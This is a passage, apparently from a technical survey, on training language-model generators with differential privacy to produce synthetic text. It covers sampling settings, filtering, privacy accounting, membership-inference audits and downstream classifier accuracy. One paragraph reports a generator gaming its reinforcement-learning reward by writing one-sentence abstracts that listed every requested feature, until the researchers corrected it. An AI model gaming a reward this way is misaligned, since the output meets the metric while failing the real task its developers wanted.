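Temperatures below 1 never seemed to help. A likely reason is that the generator then produces mostly stereotyped reviews, leaving too few unusual ones to train the classifier.

At a temperature of 1.4 without truncation, the CNN's accuracy fell to 60%, probably because there are so many rare tokens. Suppose the generator gives the obvious next word a probability of 99% and spreads the other 1% evenly over 32,000 tokens. At this temperature, those 32,000 tokens together get 42%. Real distributions are less extreme, but a few such draws are enough to turn a review into nonsense. Keeping only the top 100 tokens removes this tail and brings the CNN's accuracy back to 83.3%. BERT's accuracy falls much less, presumably because BERT was pretrained on English text, while the CNN has to learn what words mean from the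 synthetic reviews.

Best-of-N did little on IMDB. At temperature 1 without truncation, choosing from four candidates left BERT at 85.4% and the CNN at 83.5%, and used four times the computing. On Yelp, at the lowest temperature, choosing from four candidates lowered the CNN from 87.9% to 81.7%, probably because picking the most probable text reduces variety further.

On IMDB, the best combinations beat the default (temperature 1, all tokens and one candidate) by 1.9 points with BERT and 1.0 with the CNN. The real gain is probably smaller, because these are the best of 45 settings, many of which have error bars of a point or more. Kurakin and colleagues recommend the default. Privacy is another reason to use it, because the hospital would use up more of its privacy budget if it picked the best setting by its score on real notes.

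Other groups do truncate. Yue and colleagues keep the 50 most likely tokens and combine this with nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. Hu and colleagues use nucleus sampling at 95% and a temperature of 1. Light truncation looks like a low-risk precaution, since at temperature 1 the top-100 limit changed the IMDB scores by less than a point in either direction.

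### How much text to generate

Kurakin and colleagues sampled at least as many synthetic texts as there were real training texts, and measured what happened when they sampled more. These are the results for IMDB, again with prompt tuning at ε = 1:

| Synthetic reviews per real review | BERT | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.2% | 83.2% |
| 2 | 87.9% | 84.3% |
| 3 | 88.0% | 84.6% |
| 4 | 88.1% | 85.4% |
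| 5 | 88.4% | 85.7% |
| 6 | 88.7% | 85.8% |

The scores and error bars at four synthetic reviews per real one are identical to those for prompt-tuning in the main comparison, so those prompt-tuning scores probably come from about 90,000 synthetic reviews rather than 22,500.

It may seem odd that accuracy rises when the extra reviews contain nothing new about the private data. Everything the generator learned from the real reviews is in its weights, and sampling adds only random numbers. What improves is the classifier's picture of the generator. With unlimited samples, an ideal classifier would learn the rule

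P(negative | x) = π₋ p(x | negative) / [ π₋ p(x | negative) + π₊ p(x | positive) ]

where p(x | negative) is the probability that the generator writes review x after the negative prefix, and π₋ and π₊ are the shares of the two labels. The weights and the label shares determine this rule completely before anyone samples a single review. More samples bring the classifier closer to it, with smaller and smaller gains. They can't correct the rule where the generator is wrong about real reviews. The CNN gains more than BERT, probably because it starts from nothing and needs more examples.

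The right amount of synthetic text depends on the task. Yue and colleagues used 100,000 synthetic reviews to stand in for 1.9 million real ones. *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) generated 400,000 texts for each dataset, the smallest of which had 8,396 real training texts. Its results kept improving with more texts, whereas a rival method, AUG-PE, stopped improving at about 10,000. AUG-PE prompts an existing language model and uses the private data only to select among the outputs, so a large AUG-PE dataset consists mostly of variations on a small number of selected texts.

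In practice, computing time limits how many texts can be sampled. Hu and colleagues took about 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor to sample 5,000 texts from a 1-billion-weight model. At that speed, sampling six synthetic reviews for every real one in IMDB would take about nine hours, and a larger generator would take longer.

### Short texts, cut-off texts and wrong labels

Yue and colleagues found that synthetic reviews tend to be shorter than real ones, and that DP makes this worse. Reviews from their largest generator had an average length of 89.4 without DP and 84.5 with it. The effect was stronger for their smallest model and also appeared in Microsoft's customer feedback. Kurakin and colleagues report that dividing the loss by the number of tokens makes it easier for the generator to learn to write texts of different lengths, so this may help.

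Another problem is that the generator can read and write only a limited length of text. Yue and colleagues set the limit at 128 tokens for most of their experiments, and several of their published samples break off mid-sentence. Kurakin and colleagues allow 512 tokens, which is enough for about 95% of the biology abstracts that Hu and colleagues use. But the clinical notes Hu and colleagues use average around 450 tokens, so a 512-token limit must cut off many of them. This could be serious for the hospital. If a note mentions the drug reaction only in its last paragraph and that paragraph is cut off, the generator is trained on a text labeled "reaction" that doesn't mention one, and learns to write more texts with the same error.

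Some texts have the wrong label for no such reason. One sample in Yue and colleagues' paper is labeled "Hotels & Travel" but complains about the burgers at a place that "should be called Hotdog King". Another describes "an amazing experience" but has a two-star rating.

Hu and colleagues measured how often this happens when the prefix specifies eight features at once, such as the research area and the organism studied. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to record which features each synthetic abstract had. The abstracts matched 66% of the requested features without DP and only 53% with DP. These figures somewhat understate the generator's accuracy, because two runs of Gemini on the same abstracts gave the same answer for only 84% of the features.

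### Which filters are safe?

The hospital can fix some of these defects by filtering. Any filter that uses only the synthetic texts and public resources is post-processing, so it leaves ε unchanged. The hospital can delete duplicates and fragments, or check every label with a public language model. It can also replace the requested labels with ones the public model assigns, as Hu and colleagues do for the classification task in their evaluation. But filtering can reduce a classifier's accuracy, because dropping every note whose label differs from the public model's also removes the difficult cases from which the classifier could learn most. Kurakin and colleagues don't filter by default.

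A filter that consults the private records breaks the guarantee, even if its purpose is to protect privacy. Suppose the hospital deletes every synthetic note that is identical to a real one. Let r be a short, routine note that the generator writes often, and let p be the probability that at least one copy turns up in the synthetic set. If r is among the real notes, the released set never contains it. If r is not among them, the released set contains it with probability p. Taking S to be all releases that contain r, the definition of DP requires

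p ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ

No value of ε can satisfy this unless δ is at least p, and p may be close to 1. An attacker who notices that the routine note is missing can infer that it was real. Keeping only the synthetic notes that most resemble real ones leaks information in a similar way.

The hospital can filter synthetic texts against private records, but this uses some of its privacy budget. In AUG-PE, each private record votes for the synthetic text closest to it, and the method adds noise to the vote counts before using them to select texts. Tan and colleagues point out that this only works with few candidates. If 100,000 notes vote on 100,000 synthetic texts, the average count is 1, which is too small to detect under noise with a standard deviation of 10. Voting on 1,000 groups of similar texts instead raises the average to 100.

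They also tested a resampling step from Yu and colleagues (2024), which adjusts a finished synthetic set to match private statistics. The step adds complexity, but on medical abstracts under DP it changed next-word prediction accuracy by at most one point.

### Asking for more than a label

A prefix can specify more than the class. In CTCL, a system by Tan and colleagues, each text has one of about 1,300 topics. They obtained the topics by clustering more than six million Wikipedia pages, and described each with ten keywords. CTCL uses the private data to count the documents in each topic, adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10 to every count, and to privately finetune a generator that writes a document from its topic's keywords. The system then samples topics in proportion to their noisy counts.

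The generator has only 140 million weights and was first trained on 430 million public documents, each paired with a description written by another language model. The topic counts use little of the privacy budget. On medical abstracts, including them raised the noise multiplier for finetuning from 10.3 to 11.33 at ε = 1, and from 3.01 to 3.03 at ε = 4.

The table below compares CTCL with ordinary private finetuning of BART, the model underlying CTCL, and of the much larger GPT-2 XL, all at ε = 1. The first row gives the next-word prediction accuracy of a small language model trained on the synthetic texts, and the other rows give five-class classification accuracy.

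| Dataset (real training texts) | BART | CTCL | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts (75,316) | 26.7% | 34.5% | 36.8% |
| Reviews of research papers (8,396) | 25.7% | 46.2% | 45.4% |
| Yelp (1.9 million) | 66.9% | 67.7% | 68.2% |

CTCL helps a great deal on the two smaller datasets but hardly at all on Yelp, which has plenty of real text to learn from. It nearly matches GPT-2 XL, but the comparison favors CTCL because GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, was trained with batches of 256 instead of 4,096 to save computing. Much of CTCL's benefit comes from the public training. In a separate test at ε = 1, keywords alone reduced the downstream model's perplexity from 572.9 to 291.6, and the public training reduced it further to 125.6.

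Topics from Wikipedia can fit private text poorly. Hu and colleagues found that CTCL gave a child's dental record the keywords "fossil" and "dinosaur". Noise is also a problem for small datasets. Their 28,846 biology abstracts averaged about 16 for each of the 1,827 topics in the released topic model, and many topics had none. CTCL sets negative counts to zero but keeps positive ones, so noise of this size adds an average of about four nonexistent abstracts to each empty topic.

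Their own system, ACTG, replaces the topic with a table of eight features designed for the dataset. For clinical notes, these include the medical specialty, the patient's age group and the outcome. It works in three stages:

1. A language model reads each private text and fills in its eight features. This uses no privacy budget, but the hospital must trust whoever runs the model. Running an open model locally gave almost the same results.
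2. AIM, an established method for private synthetic tables, learns how the features occur together and produces artificial rows, using part of the budget.
3. A generator with 1 billion weights, privately finetuned with the rest of the budget, writes a text for each row.

AIM reproduced the features more accurately than a privately finetuned language model. Hu and colleagues attribute this to AIM using its privacy budget only on the features, while a language model also uses some on things like punctuation. They report a 20% improvement over earlier methods on MAUVE, which scores how similar two collections of text are, and a 50% improvement in matching the distribution of the features. Their version of CTCL had a larger generator but left out the public training on descriptions, so the results don't quite test CTCL at its best.

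The full system, ACTG-ARL, adds a reinforcement learning stage to recover control over the text's features, which DP had reduced from 66% to 53%. This stage adjusts the generator to increase a reward, here the share of requested features that Gemini finds in the text. The requests come from the private table generator and the texts are synthetic, so this stage doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. At first the generator earned the reward by writing one-sentence abstracts that mentioned all eight features, and MAUVE fell sharply.

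Hu and colleagues fixed this by also training the generator on good, full-length examples at the same time. For each of 50,000 feature rows, they sampled nine texts and kept the one that matched the most features. This is best-of-N with a more useful criterion than probability, and the texts they kept matched more than 70% of the features on average. The final generator followed requests almost as well as one trained without DP, and kept its high MAUVE score. The rise in matching was expected, because Gemini and the eight features served as both reward and test. Classifiers trained on the new texts also improved on a label that was not among the eight, which is better evidence that the method helped. The extra stage took about 24 hours on eight A100 processors, so it makes most sense for an organisation that needs texts with particular features on demand.

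## What does the privacy guarantee cover, and how can it be tested?

The synthetic text and every classifier trained on it get their privacy guarantee from the finetuning run, so the limits of the reported ε apply to them too. Kurakin and colleagues disclose three limits in an appendix. Their guarantee covers a single text rather than a person, their ε excludes privacy loss from the trial runs, and they calculated it as if batches were drawn independently, although they shuffled the data.

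The table uses the accounting formulas for DP-SGD to estimate roughly how much each of these points matters for the IMDB run with σ = 2.4. It keeps δ at 1/22,500 throughout.

| What the guarantee has to cover | ε |
|---|---|
| One review, one training run, independently drawn batches | 1 |
| Ten reviews by the same person | about 15 |
| Ten training runs with different settings | about 3.7 |
| One training run with shuffled batches | at most about 5.6 |

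Only the first row matches a figure that Kurakin and colleagues report. The other rows give upper bounds on leakage that the theory still guarantees, and the real leakage may be much smaller.

Any use of DP involves decisions such as the size of the budget, the unit of privacy and the definition of neighbouring datasets. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) cites guidelines on these decisions from NIST, the US standards institute, which cover how to evaluate DP guarantees (SP 800-226). The definition of neighbouring datasets alone can change ε by a factor of two. Kurakin and colleagues compare datasets with and without an extra record, while some other work compares datasets in which one record replaces another. A replacement is one removal plus one addition, so ε = 1 under the first definition can be as much as ε = 2 under the second.

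However carefully the hospital does the privacy accounting, the guarantee doesn't protect patients from the hospital's own staff, and it doesn't cover the text used to pretrain the generator. It also doesn't hide general facts. If the synthetic notes show that a drug often causes a rash, a reader can infer that a particular patient on the drug may get one, whether or not the hospital used her notes.

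### One text or one person?

The simple rule that turns ε = 1 for one note into ε = 10 for ten notes also multiplies δ by (e¹⁰ − 1)/(e − 1), or about 12,800. For the IMDB run, this would raise δ from 1/22,500 to 0.57, which is too high to give useful protection. The table's figure of 15 is the approximate ε for ten reviews without increasing δ.

Splitting long documents can shrink the unit that the privacy guarantee protects. One set of discharge summaries in *SynBench* averages about 2,700 tokens. If a hospital cut such a note into six pieces to fit the generator's limit and treated each piece as a training example, the stated ε would apply to a single piece rather than the whole note.

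To protect whole patients, the hospital has to sample patients rather than notes for each batch, combine the gradients from all of a patient's notes, and clip the combined gradient to length C. If the 100,000 notes come from 30,000 patients, the lowest achievable noise in the averaged gradient rises by a factor of about 3.3. As a compromise, the hospital can keep at most three notes per patient and calculate the guarantee for groups of three notes. Neither approach fully protects a fact that also appears in other people's records, such as a hereditary disease recorded in several relatives' files.

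### Settings chosen on real data

The uncounted trial runs affect both the people who wrote the training reviews and those who wrote the validation reviews. Each trial trains on the real training reviews again, and the comparison between trials uses the validation reviews without adding noise.

Publishing the generators from all ten trials would weaken the guarantee for the training reviews to ε ≈ 3.7. The total stays below ten because the leakage μ grows only with the square root of the number of runs. In practice, the trials affect the released text only through the chosen settings, and a choice among ten options carries at most 3.3 bits of information, so the real leak is probably tiny, though the reported ε doesn't prove that.

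This omission is common. For example, EPSVec steers an existing language model with a noisy summary of the private data. *SynBench* chose one EPSVec setting separately for each dataset and ε by comparing five values using a classifier trained on the real training set, and states that its privacy accounting leaves out this selection.

The remedy that adds the least privacy loss is to avoid tuning on private data. The hospital could look for good settings on public medical text, or start from published defaults such as LoRA at rank 8 and a clipping norm of 1. If it has to tune on the real notes, it should include every trial in its privacy accounting. Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar proved in 2019 that if the number of trials is random and only the best result is released, the total ε can be as low as three times that of one trial, at least when δ = 0.

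The validation notes are easier to protect. Suppose the hospital has 2,500 of them and scores each trial by its average next-token accuracy across them. One note can change this average by at most about 1/2,500. The hospital can add Laplace noise with scale 2/2,500 to every score and reveal only which trial has the highest noisy score. This gives the validation notes DP with ε = 1, however many trials the hospital compares, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. No note is in both sets, so the hospital doesn't have to add the two privacy losses together.

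### Shuffled batches

The accounting assumes that records are drawn independently, which is called Poisson sampling. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) contrasts this with shuffling, in which the software puts the records in random order and cuts the list into equal-sized batches.

For IMDB, one pass through the data takes about 22 batches. Under Poisson sampling, a given review appears in none of them with probability (1 − 1/22)²², or about 36%, and this uncertainty helps to hide it. Under shuffling, the review appears exactly once in every pass, so the attacker only has to work out which batch contains it.

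We can get a safe upper limit on ε for shuffled training by assuming the attacker knows which batch contains the review in each pass. Over ten passes, the review can shift ten of the noisy sums the attacker sees, each by at most C. This gives μ = √10/2.4 ≈ 1.32 and ε ≈ 5.6. The calculation treats removing a review as replacing it with a blank, so batch sizes stay the same. The true ε for shuffling may be well below 5.6, but we can't assume it is 1.

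*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the guarantees for shuffling and Poisson sampling can differ substantially over a single pass through the data. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to several passes, which most people use to finetune generators, and concluded that the gap "brings into serious question" the habit of shuffling while reporting the ε for Poisson sampling.

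The habit arose because ordinary training already uses shuffling, so developers can add DP to an existing pipeline without rebuilding it, as *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) explains. It was still common in August 2026, when *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reported that many large-scale implementations use shuffling for efficiency.

The best remedy is to train with the sampling method assumed in the privacy accounting. This is difficult mainly because Poisson batches vary in size, while hardware works best with a fixed size. Chua and colleagues describe a way to draw Poisson batches at scale with parallel computing. Truncated Poisson sampling keeps the batch size fixed by filling small batches with blanks and dropping surplus records from large ones. For IMDB, the batch size before truncation averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 31. A limit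 of 1,250 is about seven standard deviations above the average, so the software would almost never drop a record, and a tiny increase in δ accounts for the chance that it does.

### What an audit can measure

A bug in the code can break the privacy guarantee even when the accounting is correct, and Ganev and De Cristofaro point out that well-examined DP libraries have contained subtle bugs. An audit tests the finished system by attacking it. The auditor runs the procedure many times, including a given record in about half of the runs, and tries to tell from the output which runs included it, an attack called membership inference.

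Let α be the attacker's false positive rate, the share of absent records that the attacker calls present. Let β be the false negative rate, the share of present records that the attacker misses. If S is the set of outputs for which the attacker answers "present", the definition of DP gives

1 − β ≤ e^ε · α + δ, and therefore ε ≥ ln((1 − β − δ)/α)

Using the answer "absent" instead gives ε ≥ ln((1 − α − δ)/β). An attack that identifies half of the present records with 1% false positives shows that ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9. An audit can only establish a lower bound on the leakage, while the upper bound comes from the mathematical proof.

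Researchers often summarise an attack by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen record in the data gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record outside it. Random guessing gives 0.5. If δ is negligible, the two inequalities limit the AUC to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), the same ceiling as for an attacker who starts at even odds. This limit is 0.62 at ε = 0.5 and 0.98 at ε = 4.

Auditors often plant canaries, artificial records that are unusual enough for a model to memorise. Yue and colleagues planted canaries and checked whether they leaked, but *SynBench* describes their evidence as anecdotal. Estimating a lower bound on ε requires error rates, which auditors measure by testing many canaries, some included in the training data and some left out.

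### Traces in the synthetic text

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) ran such a test for an attacker who sees only the synthetic text. They finetuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, with LoRA and without DP. They did this separately on 43,296 film review excerpts from the SST-2 dataset and on 120,000 AG News articles. Each experiment had 1,000 canaries, each with an even chance of entering the training data. Those that entered appeared 12 times in the main comparison.

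In their best attack, the attacker fits a model of word pairs to the synthetic text and calculates the canary's probability under that model. Some canaries consist of common phrases and would have a high probability anyway, so the attacker divides this probability by the average from four reference models, two built with the canary and two without.

| Canaries | AUC with access to the generator | AUC from synthetic text only |
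|---|---|---|
| SST-2, real excerpts | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SST-2, artificial and unusual | 0.999 | 0.62 |
| AG News, real articles | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| AG News, artificial and unusual | 0.996 | 0.65 |

Synthetic text generated without DP leaks information about the training data, though much less than the generator does. On SST-2, a canary had to appear about eight times as often in the training data to be as easy to detect from the text alone as from the generator. This supports the advice to publish the text and delete the generator.

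The results also show that the usual canaries are a poor test of synthetic text. The generator memorises stranger canaries better, but it rarely writes anything so strange when asked for an ordinary film review, so a very strange canary leaves hardly any trace in the output. Meeus and colleagues therefore combined an ordinary beginning with an unusual ending. With canaries that appeared 16 times, a 30-word ordinary beginning raised the AUC on SST-2 to 0.76, compared with 0.67 for fully artificial canaries and 0.74 for real excerpts. On AG News, the best mixture reached an AUC of 0.72.

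These attacks are still weak. The highest detection rate in this comparison was 10% at a 1% false positive rate, which implies a lower bound of ε ≥ 2.3, even though each canary appeared 16 times and the generator had no DP protection, so its true ε was unlimited. A hospital that audits its synthetic notes and finds a low lower bound on ε therefore learns little about how private they are.

### An audit of DP generators

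*SynBench* applies a similar attack to generators that do have DP, and uses real records instead of canaries. The audit works as follows:

1. The auditors convert each record into a numerical embedding. They choose outliers as targets, including the 1% of records farthest from the rest, because unusual records are probably the easiest to detect.
2. They remove the outliers and split the remaining data, with one third as private data and two thirds as auxiliary data for the attacker.
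3. They draw 100 subsets of the private data. Each has a 50% chance of including a randomly chosen outlier.
4. They generate a synthetic dataset from each subset at each ε, and fit a model of short word sequences to it.
5. They build four reference models from the auxiliary data, two with the target and two without. The attack score is the target's probability under the model from step 4 minus its average probability under the reference models.

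The auditors then vary the score threshold for calling a target present, and compare the resulting error rates with the theoretical limit for each ε. The results cover AUG-PE and DP-Gen, the benchmark's name for finetuning a generator with DP-SGD. The datasets include PsyTAR (social media posts about drug side effects), N2C2'08 (discharge summaries) and DMSAFN (financial news).

Without DP, the attack on DP-Gen reached an AUC of 0.82 on DMSAFN, so it can detect heavy leakage. With DP, the results are erratic. On PsyTAR, the AUC was higher at ε = 0.5 (0.58) than at ε = 4 (0.39), even though a smaller ε gives stronger protection. Both values are within two standard errors of random guessing (0.5), since the standard error is about 0.06 with about 50 present and 50 absent targets. The 0.58 is also below the ceiling of 0.62 for ε = 0.5.

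More surprisingly, parts of some curves exceed the theoretical limit. AUG-PE at ε = 0.5 exceeded it at false positive rates between 10% and 20% on PsyTAR and N2C2'08, and between 80% and 90% on DMSAFN. DP-Gen exceeded its limit only at high false positive rates, starting at 80% on DMSAFN and 85% on PsyTAR.

In a stricter analysis, the auditors ran the attack 50 times for each combination of dataset, generator and ε. They converted the error rates into an estimate of ε at 81 points along each curve, and counted an excess only where the middle 95% of estimates were all above the guaranteed value. They found an excess in 5 of 32 combinations, four of them only at the extreme ends of the curve, where the estimates depend on about five records or fewer. The fifth was AUG-PE on DMSAFN at ε = 0.5, with an excess of about 0.1 at a false positive rate of 89%.

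This excess amounts to only about 0.3 records. At that false positive rate, ε = 0.5 requires the attacker to miss at least 3.3 of 50 present targets on average. An estimate of 0.6 means the attacker missed about 3.0.

An attack can exceed the bound of a valid DP guarantee only by chance, so a real excess would mean that something was wrong. *SynBench* notes that its targets were outliers, but this can't explain an excess because DP protects every record equally, however unusual it is. It also suggests that the generator may have seen some targets during pretraining, since an estimated 9.5% of PsyTAR overlaps with public web text. Such overlap is a serious privacy problem, but it is a doubtful explanation for an excess. The audit includes or excludes each target at random, and the generator's pretraining is the same either way. DP limits the difference that inclusion can make for any starting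 model, even one that has memorized the target. Pretraining could produce an apparent excess only if targets that the generator had already learned happened to be included more often than others.

That leaves errors in the code or the accounting, and sampling error, neither of which the *SynBench* team can rule out. The team had changed the DP software behind DP-Gen to convert the noise to the gradients' number format. In AUG-PE, they had found and worked around a bug that set most distances between texts to zero when calculated on a graphics processor. Both changes are in code that the guarantee depends on, but neither shows that the guarantee failed.

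Sampling error seems the most likely explanation. The excesses are mostly at the ends of the curves, they occur with two unrelated methods, and the analysis checks almost 2,600 points. The 50 repetitions also draw on the same pool of about 150 records, so the bands are probably too narrow. The team suggest running more trials or using canaries that the generator can't have seen before, and either would help settle the question.

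They also attacked the downstream classifiers. On PsyTAR at ε = 2, the attack's AUC was between 0.57 and 0.61 for classifiers trained on synthetic text, and between 0.51 and 0.57 for classifiers trained on the real posts with DP. For classifiers trained on the real posts without DP, it was only 0.45 to 0.48. The team conclude that the risk depends on the whole pipeline as well as on ε. That may be true, but differences of this size could easily be noise, especially as the classifiers without DP had the lowest AUC.

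### Why similarity checks are no substitute

Many vendors of synthetic data check privacy by measuring how close the synthetic records are to the real ones. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that half of the leading vendors rely on such checks alone. The usual checks count exact copies and measure the distance from each synthetic record to its nearest training record. The synthetic dataset passes if its records are no closer to the training data than held-out real records are.

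Ganev and De Cristofaro give two examples of synthetic data, using points on a plane, that pass every test and are obviously not private. The first is an exact copy of the held-out records. It publishes half of the real records, but it passes because the tests only measure closeness to the training data. The second consists of three unusual training records with small changes, plus 70 copies of a point at the centre. The distance test uses the 5th percentile, and three records out of 73 are only 4.1%, so they don't affect the result, and the test fails to protect the people with the most unusual records.

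Synthetic text can also leak information about its training data without containing anything that resembles a copy. In the main comparison by Meeus and colleagues, attacks based on the similarity between canaries and synthetic texts had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.60, while the word-pair attack reached 0.62 to 0.74. In a separate analysis of 50-word canaries, the synthetic text contained on average 29.6 of a canary's word pairs if the canary was in the training data, and 28.0 if it wasn't. Eight-word sequences from the canary were almost always absent in both cases. A check for near-copies would therefore miss the small shifts in word frequencies that are enough for an attack.

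Similarity checks can also fail a safe dataset, because a DP generator may produce a routine note word for word even if it never had access to that note. The checks themselves can leak private information, as can filters that consult the private records. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, attackers who can repeatedly query the similarity scores can use them to reconstruct training records.

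## How accurate are classifiers trained on synthetic text when tested on real text?

DP does not guarantee that synthetic text is useful, so the evidence has to come from the last step of the pipeline, testing the finished classifier on real texts. Kurakin and colleagues published the most detailed early results in 2023. Their models are old now, but later papers still compare their own results with these scores.

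### The 2023 experiment

Kurakin and colleagues used a generator with 8 billion weights, pretrained on about 400 billion tokens of public text. They finetuned it on three datasets that they treated as private, then trained their usual two classifiers on its output. These were a pretrained BERT with 110 million weights and a small CNN trained from scratch.

IMDB has 22,500 training and 25,000 test reviews, Yelp has 504,000 and 38,000, and AGNews has 108,000 and 7,600 news items. The main text describes all three tasks as binary sentiment classification, but the appendix lists four classes for AGNews (world, sports, business, and science and technology). The appendix must be right, because some AGNews scores are around 46%, and random guessing between two equally common classes would get 50%.

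The table gives percent accuracy on real test texts. "Real" classifiers were trained on real texts, without DP where ε = ∞ and with DP in the other rows. "Full" and "LoRA" classifiers were trained on synthetic texts from a generator adapted with full finetuning or LoRA.

| Dataset | ε | BERT, real | BERT, full | BERT, LoRA | CNN, real | CNN, full | CNN, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | ∞ | 93.7 | 93.2 | 91.6 | 90.1 | 89.8 | 89.0 |
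| | 10 | 90.6 | 84.0 | 91.3 | 78.2 | 80.0 | 87.7 |
| | 3 | 89.7 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 74.8 | 74.2 | 87.4 |
| | 1 | 88.6 | 79.1 | 90.0 | 69.3 | 64.7 | 87.6 |
| Yelp | ∞ | 97.6 | 95.9 | 96.4 | 95.6 | 89.3 | 93.7 |
| | 10 | 94.9 | 84.2 | 95.9 | 91.8 | 71.6 | 93.9 |
| | 3 | 94.6 | 84.6 | 95.6 | 90.9 | 67.9 | 93.6 |
| | 1 | 94.3 | 84.1 | 95.5 | 89.8 | 71.1 | 93.4 |
| AGNews | ∞ | 93.7 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 88.5 |
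| | 10 | 90.9 | 65.1 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 45.2 | 86.9 |
| | 3 | 90.5 | 65.3 | 89.6 | 83.2 | 45.8 | 86.3 |
| | 1 | 89.8 | 65.7 | 89.4 | 79.9 | 46.8 | 85.8 |

On IMDB, BERT reaches 93.7% accuracy with ordinary training on the real reviews, 88.6% with DP training on them at ε = 1, and 90.0% when trained on synthetic reviews from the LoRA-tuned generator at the same ε. On 25,000 test reviews, that is about 1,600, 2,850 and 2,500 mistakes. Training on the synthetic reviews is therefore more accurate than DP training on the real ones, but it still leads to nearly 60% more mistakes than training without privacy. On Yelp, accuracy falls by only 2.1 points, but the error rate almost doubles, from 2.4% to 4.5%.

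Some of this loss comes from replacing real text with generated text, not from privacy. With LoRA and no DP, BERT scores 91.6% on IMDB, so the switch to generated text accounts for 2.1 of the 3.7 lost points and the noise for the other 1.6. On AGNews, the switch accounts for 1.9 points and the noise for 2.4. These shares depend on which non-private result is used as the reference. Full finetuning without DP reaches 93.2% on IMDB, and measured from that score, nearly all of the loss is due to privacy.

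The scores for full finetuning under DP are very poor, and badly chosen training settings are a more likely main cause than noise. On AGNews, BERT gets about 65% whether ε is 1, 3 or 10, but a tenfold larger ε should have helped if noise were the main problem. Full finetuning also reached 85.5% in the separate learning-rate experiment, which almost certainly used IMDB, compared with 79.1% for IMDB in the table. Prompt tuning, which is not in the table, scored below LoRA in every private comparison.

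### Which differences are large enough to trust?

A BERT classifier trained on synthetic text from a LoRA-finetuned generator scores 0.7 to 1.4 points higher on IMDB and Yelp than one trained with DP on real data, and 0.4 to 0.9 points lower on AGNews. These margins are small. *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2024) reprints the synthetic-data scores for BERT and describes the error bars as the spread over three training runs of the classifier, so they don't show how much the result would change if someone finetuned the generator again.

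These accuracies might well vary by a point. Prompt tuning on IMDB scored 88.1% at ε = 1 and 87.4% at ε = 3, even though the ε = 3 generator was trained with less noise. For BERT, the fairest summary is that the results are about equal.

The 0.4-point gap on AGNews at ε = 1 also depends on a favourable choice of LoRA settings. The 89.4% score matches a run that applied LoRA at rank 32 to only the dense layers outside attention. (The appendix lists this setting for IMDB and rank 8 in all layers for AGNews, but the scores fit the reverse assignment.) With rank 8 in all layers, the default Kurakin and colleagues recommend, the classifier trained on synthetic text scores 88.5% on AGNews, 1.3 points below DP training on real data.

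Kurakin and colleagues gave DP training of the classifier an advantage by tuning its learning rate, weight decay and clipping norm on real data while reporting an ε that covers only one run. The ranges they searched allow 245 combinations if each step is a factor of ten. But they list no search over batch sizes and don't mention recasting the task as filling in a missing word. Li and colleagues found that batch size matters a great deal and that the recasting also helps. A stronger version of DP training could probably close a gap of one point.

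It could hardly close the gap for the CNN, which is more accurate with the synthetic text in all nine private comparisons, by 18.3 points on IMDB at ε = 1.

### How can synthetic text beat private training on the real text?

Training on synthetic text can beat direct DP training, even though direct training is the easier task, because the synthetic text can carry over what the 8-billion-weight generator learned in pretraining. The experiment's direct method, DP-SGD on BERT or a CNN, can't draw on that knowledge. The best possible private training method would do at least as well as the synthetic route. By post-processing, a classifier trained on DP synthetic text is itself a DP function of the real texts, so the synthetic route is one way of training a classifier privately.

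The pipeline can use what the generator learned from public text. Suppose the generator has already learned that disappointed viewers complain about wooden acting and wasted time. Finetuning then only has to teach it to produce such complaints, in the style of an IMDB review, when given the tag "[negative]". It can then write tens of thousands of labelled examples, and the classifier can train on them without added noise. Most of what the classifier learns may be public knowledge that the private reviews helped to select.

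Kurakin and colleagues find it notable that the generator was pretrained on a general mixture of public text rather than a collection of reviews, because people commonly assume that pretraining data helps only if it resembles the target data.

The comparison therefore changes two things at once: how private information reaches the classifier and how much public knowledge the classifier draws on. In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) treat the difference in public knowledge as a confounder, because a strong model that writes training data for a weak one improves it even without a private corpus. They list seven earlier studies of DP synthetic text, including the one by Kurakin and colleagues, none of which used a generator and downstream model of comparable size. Their benchmark uses the same pretrained model for both. In the 2023 experiment, a fair comparison would have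 been with the 8-billion-weight model itself, trained privately as a classifier on the real reviews.

The result may still be useful to someone who needs a small, cheap classifier, whether its accuracy comes from the private reviews or from the web. But it is no evidence that synthetic text preserves more of the private data than DP training would.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by pretraining the classifier on DP synthetic text and then training it on the real texts with DP. This would require splitting the privacy budget, and they leave it to future work.

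### Why the CNN gains most

DP training at ε = 1 lowers BERT's accuracy on IMDB by 5.1 points and the CNN's by 20.8. The CNN's design explains much of the difference. It represents each of the 30,000 most common words by 384 numbers, which makes 11.5 million weights, while the rest of the network has only about 0.4 million. Nearly all of the CNN's training therefore consists of learning word meanings from randomly initialized weights.

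Noise makes it very hard to learn word meanings from scratch. A word such as "tedious" appears in only a few reviews in a batch, and each review's clipped gradient is shared among all its words. DP-SGD adds noise to the parameters for all 30,000 words at every update, including words that don't occur in the batch. BERT's pretraining already captures much of what "tedious" means, so fine-tuning has to teach it little more than whether the word signals a positive or negative review.

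When the CNN trains on synthetic reviews, it still has to learn every word from scratch, but it trains without noise and more examples can always be generated. It reaches 87.6% accuracy, 2.5 points lower than with ordinary training on the real reviews.

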